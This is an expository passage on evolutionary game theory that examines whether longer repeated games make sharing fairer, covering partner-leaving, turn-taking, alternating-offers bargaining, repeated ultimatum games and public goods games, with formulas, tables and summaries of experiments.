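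The option to leave a partner undermines strategies such as tit for tat. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a mutant can defect in the first round, leave, and do the same to its next partner. It earns 3 in every round, while the residents earn 2. Because it leaves before its partner can retaliate, no value of δ protects the residents. Therefore, no equilibrium has everyone cooperating from the first round of each new partnership.

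Cooperation can survive if partners first defect on each other for a while, which the literature calls trust-building. Suppose residents defect in round one, cooperate from round two, and leave a partner who defects after round one. Because a player who leaves starts again elsewhere, strategies should be compared by the total payoff from a partnership divided by its expected length, as Graser and colleagues do in their 2024 working paper. Residents average 2δ per round. A mutant that also defects in round two expects a total of 3δ from a partnership with an expected length of 1 + δ rounds, for an average of 3δ/(1+δ). The residents therefore resist this mutant if δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.8, their partnerships last five rounds on average and the mutant's last 1.8.

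A longer period of trust-building lowers the minimum. With n opening rounds of defection, the same calculation gives

δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ c/(b−c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, two opening rounds lower the minimum δ from 0.50 to 0.37. As n grows, the minimum approaches 1/3, which is tit for tat's threshold when nobody can leave. However, the opening rounds also reduce cooperation among residents, since many partnerships end before cooperation begins.

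In simulations with 100 players, Graser and colleagues found that the option to leave increased cooperation overall. Cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave, averaged over values of δ from 0.01 to 0.95 and benefits from one to six times the cost. The exact figure depends on the range of benefits, but the option to leave did not lower cooperation at any combination of benefit and δ.

Part of the increase arises because cooperators stay together and leave defectors. The players looking for new partners are therefore disproportionately defectors, who then mostly meet one another. A single rare defector does better among residents who leave than among residents who stay and defect forever, because it can go on to exploit someone else. Once defectors are more common, leaving holds down their payoffs more effectively.

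Populations also escape from constant defection more quickly when players can leave. Defectors who leave after every round earn as much as defectors who stay, so they can spread by drift. A second mutant can then invade by defecting once, staying, and cooperating if its partner has stayed too. It earns nothing from the residents, just as they earn nothing from each other, but it averages δ(b−c) with others of its type. This route out of defection works at any δ above zero, while the corresponding route without the option to leave requires a minimum δ.

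## Do other ways of sharing become fairer as the game lengthens?

Many of them do. When players take turns at the larger payoff, or when one can exploit the other only once, the gap between their average payoffs shrinks as the game gets longer. A longer game is no fairer if one player keeps the stronger role throughout and the other gives in, as in the sharing game of Mandal and colleagues, or if a group tolerates a member who never contributes. The few experiments on repeated sharing suggest that people bargain harder when they keep the same opponent.

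### Taking turns

A partner can never finish more than T−S points ahead of a tit-for-tat player, however long the game lasts. The partner gains T−S by defecting while the tit-for-tat player cooperates, but before it can do so again, it must cooperate while the tit-for-tat player defects, which gives back the same amount. The partner therefore finishes ahead only if its last move was a defection, and then by exactly T−S. Divided by the expected number of rounds, its lead is at most (1−δ)(T−S) per round, which a constant defector achieves.

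A complier accepter gives in after one refusal. An unfair offerer's lead over this strategy grows as the game lengthens, from 0.45 per round at a discount factor of δ = 0.5 to 0.81 at δ = 0.9.

In some Prisoner's Dilemmas, players earn more by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating. With T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, two cooperators get a total of 6 points per round, while a defector and a cooperator get 7. The players can share the 7 points over time if one defects in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. The player who defects first averages (T + δS)/(1+δ) per round and the other averages (S + δT)/(1+δ), a difference of (T−S)(1−δ)/(1+δ).

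| Average per round | δ = 0.5 (2 rounds) | δ = 0.9 (10 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| First taker | 4.67 | 3.68 |
| Second taker | 2.33 | 3.32 |
| First taker's lead | 2.33 | 0.37 |
| Largest possible lead over tit for tat | 3.5 | 0.7 |

The lead in total points falls much less, from 4.7 to 3.7. The first taker has an extra turn only if the game ends after an odd number of rounds, which happens with probability 1/(1+δ), never less than one half. Turn-taking becomes more equal mainly because a similar lead is spread over more rounds.

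The arrangement also has to survive the temptation to break it. The player whose turn it is to take has no such temptation, since defecting already pays best in that round. The other player could defect as well and get P instead of S. If that breach ends the arrangement and both defect from then on, keeping to it is worthwhile when

(S + δT)/(1−δ²) ≥ P/(1−δ), or δ ≥ (P−S)/(T−P).

With these payoffs, the minimum discount factor is 1/6, which corresponds to an expected length of 1.2 rounds. In the same game, grim trigger needs an expected three rounds to sustain mutual cooperation, and tit for tat cannot sustain it at any length because 2R is less than T + S.

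Turn-taking can therefore last in games far too short to make it fair. At δ = 1/6, the first taker averages 6 points and the second averages 1, which is what each player would get if both always defected. The second taker gets at least the 3 points that mutual cooperation would bring only when δ is at least 0.75, an expected length of four rounds or more.

Identical players also need a way to settle who goes first. If both follow the same deterministic rule, their moves always match and they never start taking turns. They could choose at random until their moves differ, but each has a reason to hold out because each would rather be the first taker. *How individuals learn to take turns* treats alternation as learned behaviour, both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a congestion game, where people who choose the same option get in each other's way. But even once everyone has learned to take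 turns, a mutant that forgives breaches earns as much as the residents, so the indirect invasions that undermine reciprocity threaten turn-taking too.

### An experiment with swapped roles

Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality*, tested how people respond when cooperation benefits one partner more. They divided 770 students equally among seven versions of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the unequal versions, mutual cooperation gave one player 9 points and the other 6. With fixed roles and δ = 0.8, two players who always cooperated could expect totals of 45 and 30 points, since the game lasted five rounds on average. In another version the players swapped roles after every round, which changed the expected totals to 38.3 and 36.7.

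At δ = 0.8, students opened with cooperation in 50% of games when roles alternated and in 32% when roles were fixed and gains were unequal. Dislike of inequality doesn't seem to explain the lower rate, because cooperation was about as low, at 34%, when mutual cooperation gave both players 6 points. Lengthening the expected game from δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.8 also raised cooperation by similar amounts, from 12% to 32% with unequal gains and from 11% to 34% with equal gains.

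Bland and colleagues conclude that a model of players who care only about their own earnings predicts the overall rates accurately. When roles are fixed, the disadvantaged player can profit from cooperation only if δ is at least 0.57, the same minimum as in the game where both get 6. Swapping roles lowers the minimum to 0.44. Here swapping roles made the outcome more equal, but it also made cooperation more profitable for the disadvantaged player, and that added profit is enough to explain what the students did.

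### Bargaining by alternating offers

In the ultimatum game, only one player makes offers. In alternating-offers bargaining, a player who refuses an offer makes the next one, and the two continue until they agree on how to divide a single sum. Each round of delay multiplies the value of an agreement by the discount factor δ, either because the players are impatient or because talks break down with probability 1−δ after each refusal.

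Suppose whoever proposes keeps a share x. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer and can expect x one round later, worth δx now. The responder therefore accepts 1−x if it is at least δx. A proposer who offers no more than necessary sets 1−x = δx, which gives x = 1/(1+δ). The first proposer keeps 67% at δ = 0.5, 53% at δ = 0.9 and just over 50% at δ = 0.99.

The first proposer's lead is (1−δ)/(1+δ), the same formula as for turn-taking when T−S is 1. In both cases, the second player can have what the first one has, one round later. Turn-takers play every round, whereas bargainers who reason this way agree immediately. The possibility of a long negotiation makes their division nearly equal.

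This result depends on the players swapping roles. If the same player made every offer, the responder would get nothing at any δ below 1. Let m be the most a responder could get. The responder would accept anything above δm, so the proposer would never need to give more than δm. That means m is at most δm, which is possible only if m is zero. A longer negotiation therefore helps the responder in this game only if the responder will get a turn to make offers.

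This argument assumes that players can reason about every later round. In 1998 the economists Ken Binmore, Michele Piccione and Larry Samuelson replaced that assumption with a modified form of evolutionary stability. They found that stable strategies lead to immediate agreement, and that neither player would wait one round to get the other's share. If the first proposer keeps x, this second result requires 1−x ≥ δx and x ≥ δ(1−x), so x must lie between δ/(1+δ) and 1/(1+δ).

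At δ = 0.5, the first proposer's share can be anything from one third to two thirds. At δ = 0.9 the range is 47% to 53%, and it narrows towards one half as δ approaches 1. An evolutionarily stable split can therefore be equal in short negotiations, but must be nearly equal in long ones. In the sharing game with fixed roles, by contrast, two compliers can keep an equal split stable only if the game is below a maximum length.

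People do not bargain as the formula predicts. Most experiments use a fixed number of rounds and a sum that shrinks after each refusal. In a two-round game, the second proposer could claim all that is left, so the first should offer that amount. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) describes two extreme cases. In one, the sum shrank to a tenth after a refusal, so the first proposer should have kept 90%. In the other, it shrank to nine tenths, so the first proposer should have kept 10%. Neither division occurred, and first proposers almost never accepted that they should get the smaller part.

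Responders also refused unfair first offers when they could not earn as much later. In one experiment that recorded which information people looked up on a screen, many had not checked the size of later sums when they made their first offers. The results of an early study in which the sum shrank to a quarter were more favourable to the theory, at least after some practice, but Güth and Kocher report that later work rarely supported it. Since people start near an equal split for other reasons, an equal division in a long negotiation is weak evidence that the cost of delay produced it.

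### Other repeated ultimatum games

The effect of length can change direction even within one model. In *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (Ichinose and Sayama, 2014), a pair divides only one sum, but after each refusal it gets another try with probability r, in the same roles. Each player has a typical offer and a typical minimum demand, and the actual values vary randomly around these in each try. A population of 1,000 players reproduces in proportion to payoff for 10,000 generations, with small mutations.

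Without a second try, random variation raised offers, because a proposer who offered barely enough was often refused, but minimum demands stayed low. As r rose from 0.1 to about 0.8, offers fell slightly, because a refused proposer no longer always lost the whole sum. Above about 0.8, demands rose and offers rose with them.

A calculation shows why responders need such a high chance of another try. If offers average 0.3 of the sum, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a responder who could apply a limit precisely would do best to refuse offers below 0.15 at r = 0.5 (about 7% of offers), below 0.26 at r = 0.8 (about 34%) and below 0.31 at r = 0.9 (about 54%). At r = 0.5 a demanding responder hardly differs from an undemanding one, so selection for higher demands is weak.

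Without random variation, r has no effect in this model. The proposer would make the same offer each time and the responder would make the same demand, so the responder would gain nothing by waiting. With variation, the next offer may be better even though the same player makes it. When r is close to 1 and decisions vary widely, players evolve to demand more than they themselves would offer, because they lose almost nothing by refusing.

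Some other models leave out selection and follow how offers change from round to round. *Strategies generalization and payoff fluctuation optimization in the iterated ultimatum game* (Almeida, da Silva and Martinez, 2014) calculates total payoffs after a given number of rounds for players with differing degrees of altruism and greed. If these traits balance between proposer and responder, both have the same average payoff and the same variance. In one version, players remember nothing, so each round is like the one before and repetition by itself can't bring their average payoffs closer together. In the other, proposers adjust to the last decision.

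da Silva, Valverde and Lamb (2015), in *Randomness and Arbitrary Coordination in the Reactive Ultimatum Game*, made acceptance depend on the offer and found that this can lead to an equal split. In the simplest case, a responder accepts an offer with a probability equal to the share offered. The proposer lowers the next offer by a small step after an acceptance and raises it by the same step after a refusal. Offers below one half then rise on average, and offers above it fall.

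If the first offer is 0.1 and each step is 0.05, the average offer over the whole game is 0.14 at δ = 0.5, 0.29 at δ = 0.9 and 0.46 at δ = 0.99. Sharing clearly becomes fairer as the game lengthens, but this results from the assumed acceptance rule. Even a selfish proposer would do best by offering this responder half. The rule is also wasteful because the responder refuses half of all equal offers, so each player averages only about 0.25 per round.

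The outcome changes if proposers react to several people at once. *A Reactive-Darwinian Model for the Ultimatum Game* (da Silva, Valverde and Lamb, 2019) studies a game in which each proposer makes the same offer to four others. Offers settle at 0.16 if one acceptance is enough for the proposer to cut the offer, at 0.39 if two are needed and at 0.84 if all four must accept. More rounds bring offers closer to these values, whether or not the values are fair.

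A refusal can even benefit both players. In the stochastic ultimatum game of Patra and colleagues, suppose a slow-growing resource yields a harvest worth 1 when it is plentiful and v < 1 when it is scarce. Starting from scarcity, two players who always agree divide v each time. If they refuse whenever the resource is scarce, they divide 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, for an average of δ/(1+δ).

Refusing during scarcity therefore gives both players more if δ > v/(1−v), which is possible only when v is below one half. With v = 0.3, δ must exceed about 0.43, which corresponds to an expected length of 1.75 rounds. Patra and colleagues count only rounds with a high offer and a high demand as fair, so this pattern lowers their measure of fairness. Yet if the players split every plentiful harvest equally, they earn the same amount as each other in every round.

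### Groups and free riders

Reciprocity is harder to establish in groups than in pairs, and length compensates only partly. Consider again the public goods game that Choi and Huhh studied, with reciprocators who stop contributing after a single defection. If a share x of the population uses this rule and the rest never contribute, a reciprocator finds itself in a group of n reciprocators with probability xⁿ⁻¹. It does better than a defector if

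xⁿ⁻¹(b−c)δ/(1−δ) > c − b/n.

The table gives the resulting shares for b = 2 and c = 1.

| Group size | Minimum δ for stability | Reciprocators needed at δ = 0.9 | Reciprocators needed at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 38% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.44 | 76% | 59% |
| 20 | 0.47 | 89% | 78% |

The stability threshold barely changes with group size, but the share of reciprocators needed for reciprocity to start rises steeply, because a single defector is enough to end cooperation. Reciprocity can start from a 38% share in groups of four when games last ten rounds, but starting from the same share in groups of ten would require games of about 4,700 rounds. Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson likewise concluded in 1988 that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow.

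Reciprocators might also accept less than full participation. In 2012 Van Segbroeck and co-authors let reciprocators differ in how many group members had to contribute before they considered the outcome fair and contributed themselves. Cooperators and defectors could then coexist, and populations cycled between cooperation and defection. The standard of fairness that emerged depended on the game's payoffs.

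The standard also determines whether a longer game makes payoffs more equal. Take a group of four with b = 2 and c = 1, in which one member never contributes. If the others insist on full participation, the free rider gets 1 point ahead in the first round and no further ahead after that, so its average lead per round is 1−δ. If the others tolerate one free rider, they each earn 0.5 per round while the free rider earns 1.5, so the gap stays at 1 point per round however long the game lasts.

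This unequal form of cooperation can be stable if the game is long enough. If one of the three contributors stopped, it would earn 1 in that round, and then the other two would stop as well. Continuing is worth 0.5/(1−δ), so each contributor does at least as well by continuing if δ is 0.5 or more. The free rider has no reason to change, because contributing would lower its payoff from 1.5 to 1.

### Experiments with the same opponent

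In *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining*, Slembeck (1999) had people play the ultimatum game repeatedly against a fixed opponent. Most earlier experiments formed new pairs each round, which prevents players from building a reputation. With fixed opponents, people behaved more competitively on average and reached agreement less often. Slembeck found a significant number of "tough" players in addition to the "fair" ones known from earlier experiments.

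A player who expects to meet the same opponent again has a reason to be tough. *Learning (Not) To Yield* (Avrahami, Güth and colleagues, 2010) explains that proposers may start with the smallest offer, and responders may refuse anything less than half, hoping to profit later. If both do this, neither earns anything while the contest lasts. *Reasons for Conflict* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) likewise found that people invest in a reputation for tough bargaining.

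Frequent refusals don't necessarily make payoffs less equal, since each refusal leaves both players with nothing. Mandal and colleagues cite an experiment in which people played the same opponents repeatedly as evidence that repetition can promote fairness, and they compare its tough responders with the fair accepters in their model. The comparison is reasonable, but the fair accepters refuse only low offers, whereas Mandal and colleagues describe the people in the experiment as refusing many fair offers too.

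Avrahami and colleagues ran a longer experiment with changing partners. They divided 128 students into groups of four proposers and four responders, who played 100 rounds in randomly changing pairs. Proposers chose an offer out of 10 points while responders chose the least they would accept. Offers averaged 4.97 points and demands 4.80. Equal division was not common at first but spread during the first half of the session.

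Towards the end, fewer players chose an equal division, mainly because responders lowered their demands. Avrahami and colleagues suggest that responders no longer had a reputation to protect. If so, the prospect of further rounds had kept demands high, as it does for accepters who face complier offerers. But everyone played the same number of rounds, so practice and the approaching end could both have affected the results. Practice by itself affects how people play such games. Güth and Kocher report a review of experiments with changing partners, in which responders became less willing to accept low offers as they gained experience.

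None of these results comes from varying the chance of another round in a sharing game, so they don't test the predicted maximum threshold. A direct test would keep roles and partners fixed, allow only a high or a low share, and have both players choose at the same time. Some pairs would play with δ well below 0.526 and others with δ well above it. The researchers would also have to record how long accepters refuse low offers. If accepters give in after one refusal, low offers should become more profitable than equal ones in the longer games. If they keep refusing for most of the game, even the longest games in the experiment may be too short to reach the predicted threshold.
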